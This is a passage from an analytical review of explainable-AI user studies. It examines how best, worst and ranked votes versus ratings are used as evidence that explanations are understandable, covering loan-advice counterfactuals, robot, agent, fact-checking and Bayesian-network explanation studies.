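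Differences between the fifteen customers explain much less. Fitting separate weights for each scenario and adding up the predictions gives last-place shares of 19%, 38% and 43%, which are hardly closer to the actual shares. So the gap probably comes from differences in people's tastes, or from the two advice texts being similar enough that people who like one tend to like the other. The counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and both may be.

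The table also gives the result of each head-to-head contest. Generic advice beat no advice by 474 to 336, a much clearer win than 214 to 200. With three variants, researchers can work out these results if they record each person's best and worst votes together. Separate totals for the two columns are not quite enough, so the calculation here also needed the figure of 558.

### Where people disagreed

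Four of the fifteen scenarios show how differently the votes could fall. Each cell gives first places and then last places, out of 54:

| Customer | Decision | Specific advice | Generic advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judith | Refused, credit rating | 30 / 4 | 17 / 9 | 7 / 41 |
| Ashley | Approved, credit rating | 32 / 12 | 10 / 9 | 12 / 33 |
| Amir | Approved, card limit | 11 / 12 | 18 / 18 | 25 / 24 |
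| Evan | Refused, income | 20 / 26 | 15 / 10 | 19 / 18 |

Judith had a credit rating of F and needed a C, and 41 people ranked the text without advice last. In Ashley's case, 12 people ranked the text without advice first and 10 chose the one with generic advice, but 33 people ranked the text without advice last and only 9 ranked the one with generic advice last.

People had strong preferences about Amir's texts but disagreed about them. All three scores are within 0.02 of zero, so a reader who saw only the scores would conclude that people had no preference. But 49 of the 54 people put the text without advice first or last, and only five put it in the middle. Random voting would produce such uneven counts for the middle position in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

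The score treats Amir's ballot as a tie by design. In *Characterizing best–worst voting systems in the scoring context*, García-Lapresta, Marley and Martínez-Panero (2010) treat best and worst votes as an election and ask which properties single out a counting rule. Among scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking, counting best votes minus worst votes is the only one that makes all options tie whenever each has as many best votes as worst votes. Amir's ballot would be an exact tie if the "specific" and "no advice" texts each changed by one vote.

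Evan's scenario is the only one in which the worst votes changed the winner, and they reversed the whole order. Specific advice has the most first places, followed by no advice and then generic advice. By score, generic advice leads with +0.09, followed by no advice with +0.02 and specific advice with −0.11. Chance alone would produce differences in average rank this large more than half of the time, so this ballot is not good evidence that generic advice is the best choice for Evan.

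Specific advice got 26 worst votes in Evan's scenario and no more than 16 in any of the other fourteen. Its 20 best votes were less unusual, since it got only 11, 12 and 18 in three other scenarios. Something about Evan's specific advice put people off, and the worst votes show this much more clearly than the best votes.

### Reasons for the votes

In their written reasons, many participants called the advice about promotions and new jobs condescending or impolite. One wrote that getting a better job is "easier said than done". Another preferred the plain text because it was matter-of-fact and stayed out of Evan's personal life, and a third thought the advice was unreasonable during the COVID-19 pandemic. Singh and colleagues had taken the suggestions from ordinary financial advice websites. They conclude that people may be comfortable reading such advice on their own but not being told to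 follow it in an explanation of a refusal.

Most people who chose specific advice said it gave the customer something to do. One said the text without advice was honest but would leave the customer "wondering what to do next". People who chose generic advice liked its flexibility. One of them thought Evan could be creative about raising his income instead of just finding another job. Those who chose the text without advice often said it stated the facts or gave the threshold at which the decision would change, although the other two texts also gave that threshold. Some tried to judge whether the customer could afford to follow the advice. Only a few said they had picked a text because it was easier to read or understand.

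The six scenarios with approved loans are harder to interpret because the "advice" in them describes how the customer could have lost the loan. According to Amir's specific text, the model would have refused him if his card limit had been above $5,000, and he could reach this amount by raising his limit. One participant commented that a customer whose loan was approved doesn't care what might have happened.

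Singh and colleagues tentatively suggest that people accept an explanation without advice more readily when the news is good. This fits the first-place votes, as such an explanation came first in 20% of rankings for refused loans and 31% for approved ones. But it came last almost as often for approved loans (51%) as for refused ones (53%). Opinion was therefore more divided after good news, and it is doubtful that the explanation was more acceptable.

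*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), a choice-based survey, found that counterfactual explanations were unpopular with users unless they followed a negative outcome such as a refused loan. This does not contradict the apparently opposite result from Singh and colleagues, because all three of their texts contain a counterfactual. A worst vote depends on the options offered, and their participants could reject a counterfactual on its own but not counterfactuals altogether.

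Individual taste mattered too. One participant put specific advice first in 13 of the 15 scenarios, another put no advice first in 12, and a third put generic advice first in 12. Singh and colleagues used a regression model to predict each first place from the participant's general leanings, and found that adding the scenario improved the model significantly. They measured those leanings by the share of first places the participant gave to each text. That share included the vote being predicted, so the model's fit probably makes people look more predictable than they are. Still, differences as large as those among these three participants would be hard to explain by chance alone. The link between scenario and choice was a little weaker for last places than for first places (0.21 against 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1), which fits with people rejecting the plain text in almost every scenario.

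### Suitable is not the same as understandable

The participants were choosing what to send a customer, so the text they ranked last is the one they least wanted to send, which isn't necessarily the one they found hardest to understand.

A follow-up study suggests that a preference for advice may have little to do with clarity. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked about 80 people which of two explanations was "more actionable", for loan decisions or for predictions that an employee would resign. People chose explanations with advice more often than plain counterfactuals in both settings. A separate group of about 80 rated the explanations on seven statements, including "The information is clear and easy to understand". Ratings on that statement did not differ significantly between explanations with advice and plain counterfactuals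 in either setting (p = 0.82 and 0.87).

The study had only about 40 raters per setting, so it could have missed a small difference in clarity. In the loan setting, but not the employee setting, advice also did better on another statement, that the information helped people understand the reasons for the decision. So it would be too strong to say that advice does nothing for perceived understandability. Neither study tested whether people can do more with the explanations they prefer.

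In the follow-up, Singh and colleagues also asked whether the information was socially appropriate, a question they added because of the complaints about condescension. Advice and plain counterfactuals again scored about the same. In the loan setting, the raters imagined being the applicants, which is closer to Evan's position than playing his loan officer. But the question covered several customers, and advice that is fine for one can offend another, as the votes on Evan's texts showed.

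Singh and colleagues published the original study in a journal in 2023, with the same main conclusion. The journal version reports two online studies, one quantitative and one qualitative, each covering loans and employee satisfaction. Participants significantly preferred both kinds of advice to none, and individual preferences and social factors again affected the choice. The counts above come from the 2021 version. In that version, the first-place counts alone only weakly support a preference for generic advice over no advice, but the last-place counts and the head-to-head result of 474 to 336 support it well.

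### What a worst vote cannot say

A worst vote does not show why someone rejected a variant. Singh and colleagues asked participants to explain only why they preferred their first choice to the other two. Some people mentioned what they disliked about the others, but nobody had to explain their last choice. The 41 people who put Judith's plain text last may have found it unhelpful, cold or unclear, and the count does not separate these reasons. This is a serious gap for understandability, since a confusing text and a rude one need different fixes. Asking for a reason for the worst vote would add about a minute to each ballot and would probably be more useful than asking for a second paragraph about the winner.

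A worst vote does not show that a variant is bad, since every ranking has a last place. Best votes have a similar problem, which *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2020), a study of how a robot should explain its mistakes, addressed with a second question. It asked 120 people to pick the best explanation and then score it from 1 to 5, in case it was only the best of a poor set. Asking people to score their worst choice too would show whether it was only the least good of a good set.

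In approval voting, voters can mark a subset of the options as acceptable (García-Lapresta and Martínez-Panero, 2025, *Combining the Borda Count with Approval and Disapproval Voting*). A ballot with one best and one worst vote does not record which options voters find acceptable. If 50 of the 54 participants had marked Judith's plain text as acceptable, its 41 last places would count much less against it.

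Forced worst votes also hide ties, because someone who finds two texts equally bad can vote against only one of them. For such cases, García-Lapresta and colleagues suggest approval-disapproval voting, which lets people approve of any number of options and disapprove of any number of others. In Evan's case, a participant who found both advice texts condescending could then have rejected both. Only 10 people put his generic advice last, but some of the 26 who put his specific advice last may have disliked the generic advice almost as much.

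Ranking a text last may also take less thought than directly answering "which is worst?". With three texts, participants who have chosen a first and a second don't have to consider the last. Singh and colleagues screened out careless participants by reading their reasons for the first choice, so someone who chose the first text carefully and ordered the other two at random would have passed. Such participants would make the last-place counts of those two texts more similar. Careless ranking is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 212 and 422, but it could easily hide a small gap.

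## Studies that use votes or rankings as evidence of interpretability

The loan study collected full rankings and reported both the top and bottom ranks. Most of the studies below asked people for less than a full ranking, or published only part of what they collected. The older ones, from 2018 to 2022, mostly tested charts and template sentences about robots, cars and simple simulated agents. More recent studies often test texts written by a large language model, which read fluently whatever their content. The older results may therefore be weak evidence of which explanations people would prefer today, but the voting methods have hardly changed.

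### Picking the best of several

In *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2020), Zachary Taschdjian told people about a robot that had folded a shirt inside out, presumably because it couldn't see the label. He then asked them to "pick the best explanation". There were three types:

- contrastive: the other shirts have a label inside the collar, and this one doesn't
- causal: the robot saw no label, so it couldn't tell whether the shirt was inside out
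- example-based: the last three shirts had labels inside the collar

Each type of explanation came as text, as icons and as a chart. Each participant saw just one type, in all three formats, and so voted only on the formats.

| Type shown | Text | Icons | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 25 | 12 | 4 |
| Causal | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Example-based | 21 | 11 | 9 |

The votes add up to 122, although the study had 120 participants. Taschdjian reports a clear preference for text, especially contrastive text. Text won overall, with about half of the votes, but in the causal group the three formats were so close that random voting would produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time. The claim about contrastive text has less support, because participants didn't compare it with the causal or example-based text. It got more votes than the causal text, but one of the alternatives to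 it was a chart that hardly anyone chose. The formats also appeared in the same order in every group, which may have helped one of them.

When participants scored their chosen explanation afterwards, nearly 60 people gave it a 4 out of 5 and nearly 50 gave it a 5. So most people thought they had picked a good explanation, not just the least bad one. Participants didn't score the explanations they had passed over, so those may have been almost as good.

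Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *illuMinaTE*, asked 114 university students to imagine taking three online courses. A model had predicted whether they would pass or fail each one, and the students chose their preferred explanation of the prediction from sets of four. Three in each set came from the paper's new method, in which a language model rewrites the output of a standard explanation technique according to a theory from social science. The fourth was a baseline that presented the technique's output without this rewriting. All four combined text with a graph.

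The headline result is that students preferred the new explanations 89.52% of the time. Three of the four options were new, so students choosing at random would have picked a new one 75% of the time. The baseline still did badly, with about 10% of the choices instead of 25%. In a direct comparison with the baseline, any one new explanation would be preferred at most 89.52% of the time, because everyone who picked the baseline preferred it to all three. If the new explanations were equally popular and Luce's rule held, each would be preferred about 74% of the time. The new explanations probably resemble each other, in which case many of the same people like all three and the true figure is higher than 74%.

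Swamy and colleagues base their argument that the explanations are understandable on readability formulas and a checklist, not on these votes. The formulas measure things like sentence length and vocabulary. GPT-4o, one of the three language models that wrote the explanations, filled in the checklist. Neither measure shows whether the students understood the explanations.

A best vote can also be used to check whether voters are consistent. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), crowdworkers scored several descriptions of what a neuron in an image model responds to, and then picked the description that fit best. The researchers checked whether the workers' picks were consistent with their scores.

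### Choosing between two

The earliest of these studies is *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018). In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The agent in this study had to cross a small grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. The 82 participants saw pairs of explanations, some about the agent's next move and some about its whole strategy, and selected the one from each pair that most helped them understand its behaviour.

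This question is better than most because it asks about understanding the agent, not just about liking a text. The paper doesn't report how many votes each explanation received, only which properties people said had influenced their votes, such as length or the amount of information. Most often, people said they preferred explanations that covered the strategy and gave plenty of information. Such accounts may not be accurate. When Taschdjian asked people to explain their choices, he got answers like "It was the most clear", and he suspects that they didn't know why they had chosen as they did.

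Van der Waa and colleagues also point out that the agent's best move was usually obvious on such a simple grid, so an explanation of that one move may have seemed trivial. They present the study as a pilot and conclude only that people tend to favour explanations about strategy.

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) also used grid maps, with a robot's route marked on them. Each of 100 participants saw three maps and chose their preferred explanation from several groups. A plain explanation only states the action, as in "We move east at grid 10." Two of the alternatives add a reason, either that the move leads to the shortest route or that it leaves the most flexible route. Another, called selective, covers only the squares where the direction makes a real difference.

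| Comparison | New version | Plain version | Neither of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-route reason | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Flexibility reason | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Selective | 26.3% | 57.7% | 16% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that people prefer both kinds of reason to the plain version. The percentages fit a total of 300 answers, three from each person. On that basis, the flexibility reason's lead is fairly convincing, but the shortest-route reason's lead could be due to chance. The clearest result went against the new method, with people strongly preferring a list of every move to a summary of the important ones.

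Another comparison tested an explanation with both reasons, limited to the important squares, against three versions that each had only one of these features. It got the most votes, with 28.7%, and the others got 27%, 23.7% and 20.7%. With 300 answers, random voting would produce differences this large about one time in five. Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that people preferred the combined version about as often as the simpler ones.

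Both studies suggest that people vote for explanations with more information, perhaps because the extra information helps them or because a longer text looks more thorough. Singh and colleagues padded their shortest text to avoid this ambiguity, but neither van der Waa and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues kept length constant.

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to compare popular explanation methods for models that classify images, text, audio and sensor data. In almost every domain, the workers preferred explanation by example, which justifies a decision by showing similar cases. The exception was a model that judges the sentiment of a text, where they preferred LIME, which marks the words that influenced the decision.

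The exception makes sense, since a few marked words in a short review are easier to take in than marked patches of an audio signal. The study's aims were to find out which style of explanation users prefer and which methods "are better in explaining model decisions". The votes are evidence only on the first question, because the second requires checking the explanations against the models, which voters can't do. Similar cases are easy to look at and may seem convincing even if they had little to do with the decision.

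A smaller study shows how much voters can differ. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025), 14 people chose between software explanations written by ChatGPT and ones written by hand. They chose the manual explanation 447 times out of 812 (55%). The researchers call this preference slight but statistically significant. A chi-square test on the pooled choices gives a significant result, but it treats each person's choices as independent of one another. The voters were unanimous in only three cases, always for the manual text. The majority preferred ChatGPT's text for 9 reviews and the manual text for 18. The researchers conclude that the perceived quality of an explanation depends heavily on context and on the person, and the data support this better than they support a general preference for either kind of explanation.

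### Ranking all of them

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) collected much more information from each voter. Its 189 participants watched three short clips of a simulated car on a highway. After an action such as a lane change, they ranked seven explanations by preference, with no ties. Four came from the paper's new method, which looks for causes of the car's decision, and three came from older methods that use rules of thumb. All seven used the same sentence template, so they differed in content but not in style.

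The explanations also differed in the type of information they gave: the current situation (such as which lane the car is in), the rewards the car is trying to earn, the probabilities of different outcomes, or the value of future situations. The new method produced one explanation of each type. The older methods covered the first three types, with one explanation each.

| Place | Explanation |
|---|---|
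| 1 (tie) | New method, current situation |
| 1 (tie) | New method, future value |
| 3 | Older method, current situation |
| 4 (tie) | New method, rewards |
| 4 (tie) | New method, probabilities |
| 6 | Older method, rewards |
| 7 | Older method, probabilities |

For every type that both methods covered, people preferred the new version. This is good evidence that they preferred the new method's content, but in some cases the older explanation was weak. In one, the reason given for the car moving to the right lane was that it was in the left lane. The new version added that a collision in the left lane was about two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. Most people would prefer the new version even without any theory of causation.

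Nashed and colleagues then asked which type of information people prefer. They collapsed each person's ranking by ordering the types according to their highest-ranked explanations. If someone ranked a situation explanation first, a reward explanation second and another situation explanation third, the situation type came first and the reward type second. In the collapsed rankings, the current situation ranked above future value, which ranked above rewards and probabilities.

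This method favours types with more entries. Future value had one explanation on the ballot, and the other types had two each. If people ranked at random, the better of two entries would beat a single entry two times out of three. Before the explanations were collapsed into types, the new method's situation and future-value explanations were tied. Afterwards the situation type was ahead, because the older situation explanation, which came third overall, also counted towards it. Its lead may come from the extra entry rather than a preference for that type of information. The finding that future value beat the other two types is more credible, because it did so despite having fewer entries. A fairer test would compare only the four explanations from the new method.

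The most recent ranking study has far fewer voters. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method for explaining why a model is unsure whether a claim is true. CLUE finds the passages where the claim and two pieces of evidence agree or conflict, and has a language model write an explanation around them. One version only lists the passages in the prompt, while the other, here called the steered version, also directs the model's attention to them as it writes. The baseline is an ordinary prompt that asks the model to point out the conflicts itself. The study appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints it, so the two count as one study.

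Twelve people each ranked the three explanations for ten claims, on five criteria. That makes 120 rankings per criterion. A lower average rank is better:

| Criterion | First places for both CLUE versions | Average rank, baseline | Average rank, CLUE | Average rank, steered CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73% | 2.025 | 1.892 | 1.867 |
| Consistency | 72% | 1.875 | 1.783 | 1.817 |
| Non-redundancy | 76% | 2.050 | 1.908 | 1.833 |
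| Coverage | 72% | 1.967 | 1.775 | 1.758 |
| Overall quality | 68% | 1.967 | 1.908 | 1.925 |

Sun and colleagues write that people put CLUE first about twice as often as the baseline. But two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random ranking would also put it first twice as often, or about 67% of the time. On overall quality, it came first 68% of the time. The results for the other criteria are better, and all favour CLUE, but the differences in average rank are small for 120 rankings from twelve people.

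The voters also agreed very little. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They calculated it for each criterion on two sets of claims from each of two datasets. Of the twenty values, eighteen are below 0.16, and most of those are close to zero. The other two are 0.44 and 0.49. They describe the agreement as "moderate to low" and attribute it to the complexity of the task and to individual differences.

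They also report a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. Steered CLUE did better on an automatic test of faithfulness, while plain CLUE ranked higher on overall quality by an average of 0.017 places, or two places in total across all 120 rankings. Steered CLUE had the better average rank on three of the four other criteria. These rankings are little evidence of a trade-off, though one may well exist.

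### Who prints the worst votes

*What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) is the only one of these studies that reports votes for the worst explanation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events linked by probabilities. The paper explains a network about a homicide case in four ways: as a tree of arguments, as scenarios, as a table with three levels of detail, and in sentences. Twenty people said which explanation was easiest to understand and which was most confusing, and they could also choose the network diagram itself.

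The diagram and the scenarios were voted easiest with 11 votes, though it is unclear from the paper whether each got 11 or they got 11 between them. The table was voted most confusing with 11 votes, followed by the sentences with 8. Four people found the sentences easiest, so publishing only the "easiest" votes would have hidden that twice as many found them the most confusing.

Ten participants said the table was confusing, and five of them blamed its levels, which the method's inventors had given no guidance on reading. Six found the wording of the sentences unnatural, and five didn't know what the label "infinite" in the tree meant. These comments are more useful than the votes for improving the explanations, because they show specific problems, some of which, like an unclear label, are easy to fix.

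Butz and colleagues don't report every count, so readers can't calculate a best-minus-worst score for all five options. Singh and colleagues give complete tables of the most and least preferred texts in the loan study, and their appendix lists each participant's first choices. Both studies date from 2021. They are too few, and too far from a random sample, to show how often researchers in the field treat votes or rankings as evidence of interpretability, but none of the 2025 studies described here does so.

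Many studies had no worst votes to report, because a choice between two explanations has no separate worst vote, and the robot and student studies asked only for the best. The ranking studies collected last-place rankings but did not report them. Nashed and colleagues report the probability that people preferred each explanation to each of the others. Readers can calculate average ranks from these probabilities, but not how often an explanation came first or last, so an explanation that divided people can look like one that most people ranked in the middle.

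Sun and colleagues publish first places and average ranks, but readers can't tell from the paper whether one of the two CLUE versions was often the worst of the three explanations. With three explanations and no ties, the share of last places equals the average rank plus the share of first places, minus 2. For example, an explanation with 50% of first places and an average rank of 1.7 would have 20% of last places. This calculation doesn't work here because Sun and colleagues allowed ties, which lower the average ranks, and combined the first places of the two CLUE versions. A table with the number of first, second and third places for each explanation would have taken up no more room.

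A ranking can mislead even when researchers report it well. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), researchers considered asking people to rank competing descriptions of the same neuron. But one method had taken its concepts from a different collection of images, so most of its descriptions would have seemed irrelevant to the images shown. The researchers therefore had people judge each description separately. Butz and colleagues had a similar problem. They acknowledge that the homicide case may have helped the scenarios because it came from the paper that introduced the scenario method.

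### What the questions asked

The questions in these studies differ more than their conclusions do:

| Study | What people had to choose | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* | The best explanation | People prefer text, and charts have the least "explanatory power" |
| Swamy and colleagues | The preferred explanation | Students prefer the new explanations |
| van der Waa and colleagues | The one that helped most to understand the agent's behaviour | People favour explanations about strategy |
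| Chen and colleagues | The preferred explanation | Contrastive explanations can increase understanding and trust |
| Nashed and colleagues | An order of preference | People prefer explanations based on causes |
| Sun and colleagues | An order on each of five criteria | CLUE is more helpful and informative, less redundant and more consistent |
| Butz and colleagues | The easiest to understand and the most confusing | Scenarios are the easiest after the diagram itself |

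Only two of these questions mention understanding, and the word has a different meaning in each. Butz and colleagues asked which explanation was easiest to understand, much as Rossberg and colleagues asked which one people understood better. Van der Waa and colleagues asked which explanation helped people understand the agent. The sentence about the car in the left lane is perfectly clear but explains almost nothing, so it would do well on the first question and badly on the second.

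The survey by Butz and colleagues suggests that people distinguish between ease and insight. The diagram and the scenarios tied for first on ease, with 11 votes each. The diagram again got 11 votes for giving the most insight, but the scenarios got only 4 of the 20.

Votes for the "most helpful" explanation depend on what it is supposed to help with. Sun and colleagues told participants to look for information that helps to evaluate the claim and the fact check. An explanation could win by summarising the evidence well, even if it gave the wrong reason for the model's uncertainty. In *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025), participants imagined having visited and liked ten places, then chose the "most informative explanation" from five that said why they would like another place. That wording favours content over clarity, so a dense text could win. "Best" and "preferred" leave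 the standard to the voter, so two people may vote for the same text for different reasons.

Some researchers draw only conclusions that their question can support. Nashed and colleagues measured a preference and claim only that. Van der Waa and colleagues claim less than their question would have allowed, because they asked about understanding but report only what people favour.

Taschdjian introduces his study as an evaluation of how well explanations support human understanding, but a vote for the best of three formats doesn't measure that, let alone "explanatory power". In her thesis, Sun describes her explanation techniques as designed to help people understand model decisions, but none of the five ranking criteria for CLUE covered this. Chen and colleagues did measure understanding, with a separate rating, so their claim doesn't depend on the votes. But they also report that the version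 with all three features didn't increase understanding as they had expected, a result missing from their abstract.

Butz and colleagues ask the most direct question and are the most careful about it. They state that they measured only how well participants thought they understood the explanations, not how well they actually understood them.

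## When the same explanations are both voted on and rated

One explanation can beat another by a wide margin in a vote even when the two get about the same score. Rossberg and colleagues found this when they randomly assigned people either to vote on pairs of explanations or to rate the explanations separately.

The researchers worked with two datasets, one on customers who might leave a phone and internet company and one on medical measurements that help predict whether someone smokes. About 30 people rated how understandable each input feature was. For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative features.

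| Dataset | Only in the easy-feature version | Only in the informative version | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Internet service, total charges, monthly charges | Time as a customer, online backup, online security | Tech support, contract |
| Medical | Age, weight | Gtp (a liver enzyme), serum creatinine | Height, gender, haemoglobin |

Using the easier features barely reduced accuracy. Both versions used the same sentence template, which gives the prediction, lists the features that support it and mentions any that point the other way. For example, one text gives the prediction that a customer will leave, lists a month-to-month contract, fibre-optic internet, no tech support and above-average monthly charges as support, and mentions that low total charges point the other way.

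Sixty people voted on five pairs from each dataset, choosing the explanation they understood better. Another 59 people rated two explanations of each kind from each dataset. They responded to ten statements on a scale from 1 to 5, so the totals could range from 10 to 50.

| Result | Customers | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, easy-feature against informative | 185 to 115 | 200 to 100 |
| Estimated preference for easy-feature (95% interval) | 64.5% (55.3 to 72.8) | 71.5% (59.3 to 81.3) |
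| Average rating, easy-feature | 29.55 | 31.16 |
| Average rating, informative | 28.52 | 31.08 |
| Difference in ratings (95% interval) | 1.03 (−0.45 to 2.51) | 0.08 (−0.80 to 0.97) |
| p-value for the difference in ratings | 0.171 | 0.851 |

Both majorities in the votes are statistically significant, but neither difference in the ratings is. Rossberg and colleagues put more weight on the votes. They call the forced choice a more sensitive comparison and note that nobody has validated the rating scale.

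### Are votes just more sensitive?

One argument for votes is that they remove personal differences in how people use a scale. Suppose one person gives two explanations 24 and 25 points, and another gives them 37 and 38. Both people think the second explanation is slightly better, but their scores are 13 points apart. If they voted instead, the second explanation would get both votes, and the 13-point difference wouldn't affect the result.

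In this study, some people gave consistently higher scores than others. After accounting for the type of explanation, these differences made up 55% of the remaining variation in ratings in the customer data and 80% in the medical data.

Differences in how high people rate overall can't explain why the ratings showed no clear difference, because each person rated both kinds of explanation and the statistical model gave everyone their own baseline. Votes would have an advantage over a study in which one group rates the first variant and another rates the second.

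A simpler reason the votes were more sensitive is that there were more of them. The voters made 300 comparisons per dataset, while the raters scored only 118 explanations of each kind. If the raters had scored 300 of each kind and the gap in the customer data had stayed at 1.03 points, it would probably have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. The gap of 0.08 points in the medical data would still not have been significant, with a p-value of nearly 0.8.

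Voters also had fewer questions to answer. Each voter answered ten in total, while each rater responded to 80 statements. A researcher who only wants to know which of two versions people favour would get more comparisons per answer from a vote.

The figures published by Rossberg and colleagues can be used to estimate how large the gap in ratings should have been if votes and ratings measured the same thing with the same amount of random variation. They did not do this calculation themselves. The customer vote corresponds to a gap of about 2.4 points, just inside the 95% interval for the ratings. The medical vote corresponds to a gap of about 2.1 points, more than twice the upper end of its interval.

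Judgements might vary less at random when people can see both texts at once. But even if the true medical gap were 0.97 points, the top of the interval, a two-to-one majority would require the random variation in the votes to be less than half as large as in the ratings. The interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the rating model assumes that everyone favours the easier version by the same amount. Still, greater sensitivity explains the customer results well but the medical results poorly.

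### Judging side by side

Psychologists distinguish between joint evaluation, in which people judge options side by side, and separate evaluation, in which they judge each option on its own. The two can lead to different preferences because some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. For example, most people can't tell whether a 400-page manual is thorough for its subject, but they can see that it is longer than a 200-page one.

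This could have happened with the medical explanations. Someone who doesn't know what Gtp is can still follow a sentence saying that a person's Gtp is above average and that this points towards smoking. When the same sentence appears next to one about weight, the unfamiliar word stands out. Readers would then easily choose the explanation about weight as the one they understood better, even if the unfamiliar word would have caused them little trouble had they read the Gtp explanation alone.

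The ratings were only partly separate evaluations, though, because each rater saw both kinds of explanation, in random order, and could compare a new one with those they remembered. In a fully separate design, each person would see only one kind.

*Influencing Preferences for Different Types of Causal Explanation of Complex Events* (2014) provides direct evidence that being able to compare explanations can change which ones people prefer. In three experiments, college students judged single-cause and multiple-cause explanations of the US economic collapse of 2007 to 2008 and of the US military's sudden success in Iraq in 2007. Students preferred the complex explanations when they could compare them with simple ones, but the preference for simple explanations grew when they could not.

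Malaysian students of Chinese ethnicity preferred complex explanations more than American students did, but this difference disappeared when the students could not compare explanations. So a vote may exaggerate group differences that would hardly matter when each user sees only one explanation.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, also reports that people tend to prefer complex explanations to simple ones when they can see and compare both. This may partly explain why voters in the robot and simulated-agent studies favoured explanations with more information. Extra detail is easy to notice when a shorter text is beside it, but someone who reads only the shorter text may not notice that anything is missing.

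People do not always prefer complex explanations, however. In four studies, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020, *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*) found that people think a satisfying explanation should be about as complex as the event it explains. *Explainable agency* (2024) describes one of their comparisons, between scenarios with one relevant detail and scenarios with three. Satisfaction rose with the complexity of the explanation in both cases, but faster for the scenarios with three details. The same review cites work in which people favoured simple explanations more strongly for physical systems than for social ones.

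These findings don't predict that the easy-feature version would win, because both versions cited five features and so gave the same number of causes. The one with more familiar words won. Comparing explanations probably draws attention to the most visible difference between them, which may be the amount of detail in one study and a technical term in another.

### Did the votes and ratings ask the same thing?

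The voters and the raters also answered different questions. The voters were asked only about understanding, while each rating was the sum of responses to ten statements. Some statements were about ease, such as whether the explanation was incomprehensible or took a long time to understand. Others were about whether it was interesting or useful, whether the rater had learned something from it, and whether the rater believed the model would make accurate predictions.

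The same explanation could score higher on some of these statements and lower on others. One that mentions a liver enzyme may be harder to follow than one that mentions weight, but it may also be more interesting and seem more expert. If it lost one point on each of two statements about ease and gained one on each of two others, the total would not change. The medical ratings could therefore reflect overall quality accurately without showing a difference in perceived understandability. Publishing the average for each statement would show whether this happened.

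Votes can also reflect whether people agree with the reasons in an explanation. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), people wrote why they preferred some explanations of an AI's decisions to others. In 135 responses (19.3%), they based their preference on whether the explanation mentioned features they considered critical or unnecessary. Some participants objected to all demographic features, such as gender, marriage or age.

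The way Rossberg and colleagues chose their features makes this more likely. In the example they print of their understandability scale, three of the eight statements are about whether a feature should be used for the prediction, whether it is important and whether it is fair. The easy-feature version may therefore have contained features that people approved of as well as features they understood. For instance, high monthly charges are an obvious reason to leave a phone company, but online backup is not. A voter who chose the text about charges might have meant that charges made sense as a reason.

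### How to tell the readings apart

Each of these readings makes a prediction that a further study could test:

| Possible reason for the gap between votes and ratings | What a new study should find |
|---|---|
| Votes are more sensitive | More ratings reveal a small but steady difference |
| Side-by-side display magnifies the difference | Ratings given side by side differ more than ratings by people who see only one version |
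| The questions differ | Ratings on the statements about ease differ, while the others do not |
| People vote for reasons they agree with | Votes follow people's opinions about the features, even among features they understand equally well |

A study could test the second prediction by randomly dividing people into three groups and asking them all the same question about understanding. The first group would rate one version without seeing the other, the second would rate both side by side, and the third would vote. If the ratings differed only in the second group, the side-by-side display would be the likely cause. If they differed by the same small amount in the first two groups and the vote produced a clear majority, the more likely explanation would be that voting is more sensitive than rating.

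The study would have to be larger than the original. For an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in the customer ratings, it would need about 250 raters, if each rated four explanations as before and nothing else changed. For a difference of 0.08 points in the medical ratings, it would need almost 15,000. Few researchers would pay for that, and such a small difference would probably matter little. Even a statistically significant result wouldn't show that the difference matters to users, because that would require testing them on a task.

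Whether people vote or rate probably matters less when the difference between explanations is large. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested a method that generates images to show what parts of a neural network respond to. In one study, 58 people scored images from 1 to 5 for how well they matched a word or a set of reference photos, and gave the new method far more high scores than the older methods. The new method also did best in a second study, where people chose between options. According to the paper, the older methods often produced repetitive patterns that people couldn't recognise, so the difference would have been easy to see without a direct comparison.

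### Why one study rejected a ranking

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, Biagio La Rosa and Leilani Gilpin considered a ranking but chose independent ratings. Their explanations are short labels for what a neuron in an image model responds to, such as "cat or dog". They compared three methods. The oldest needs images in which people have marked every object by hand, another uses a program that recognises a fixed list of objects, and the new one lets users supply their own list.

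One of the models La Rosa and Gilpin tested identifies bird species. Its bird photos had no suitable hand-made markings, so the oldest method had to use photos of everyday scenes and produced labels such as "pool table" and "car". La Rosa and Gilpin thought it would be unfair to rank such labels next to bird photos. They considered showing two sets of photos with each question, but expected that to confuse people.

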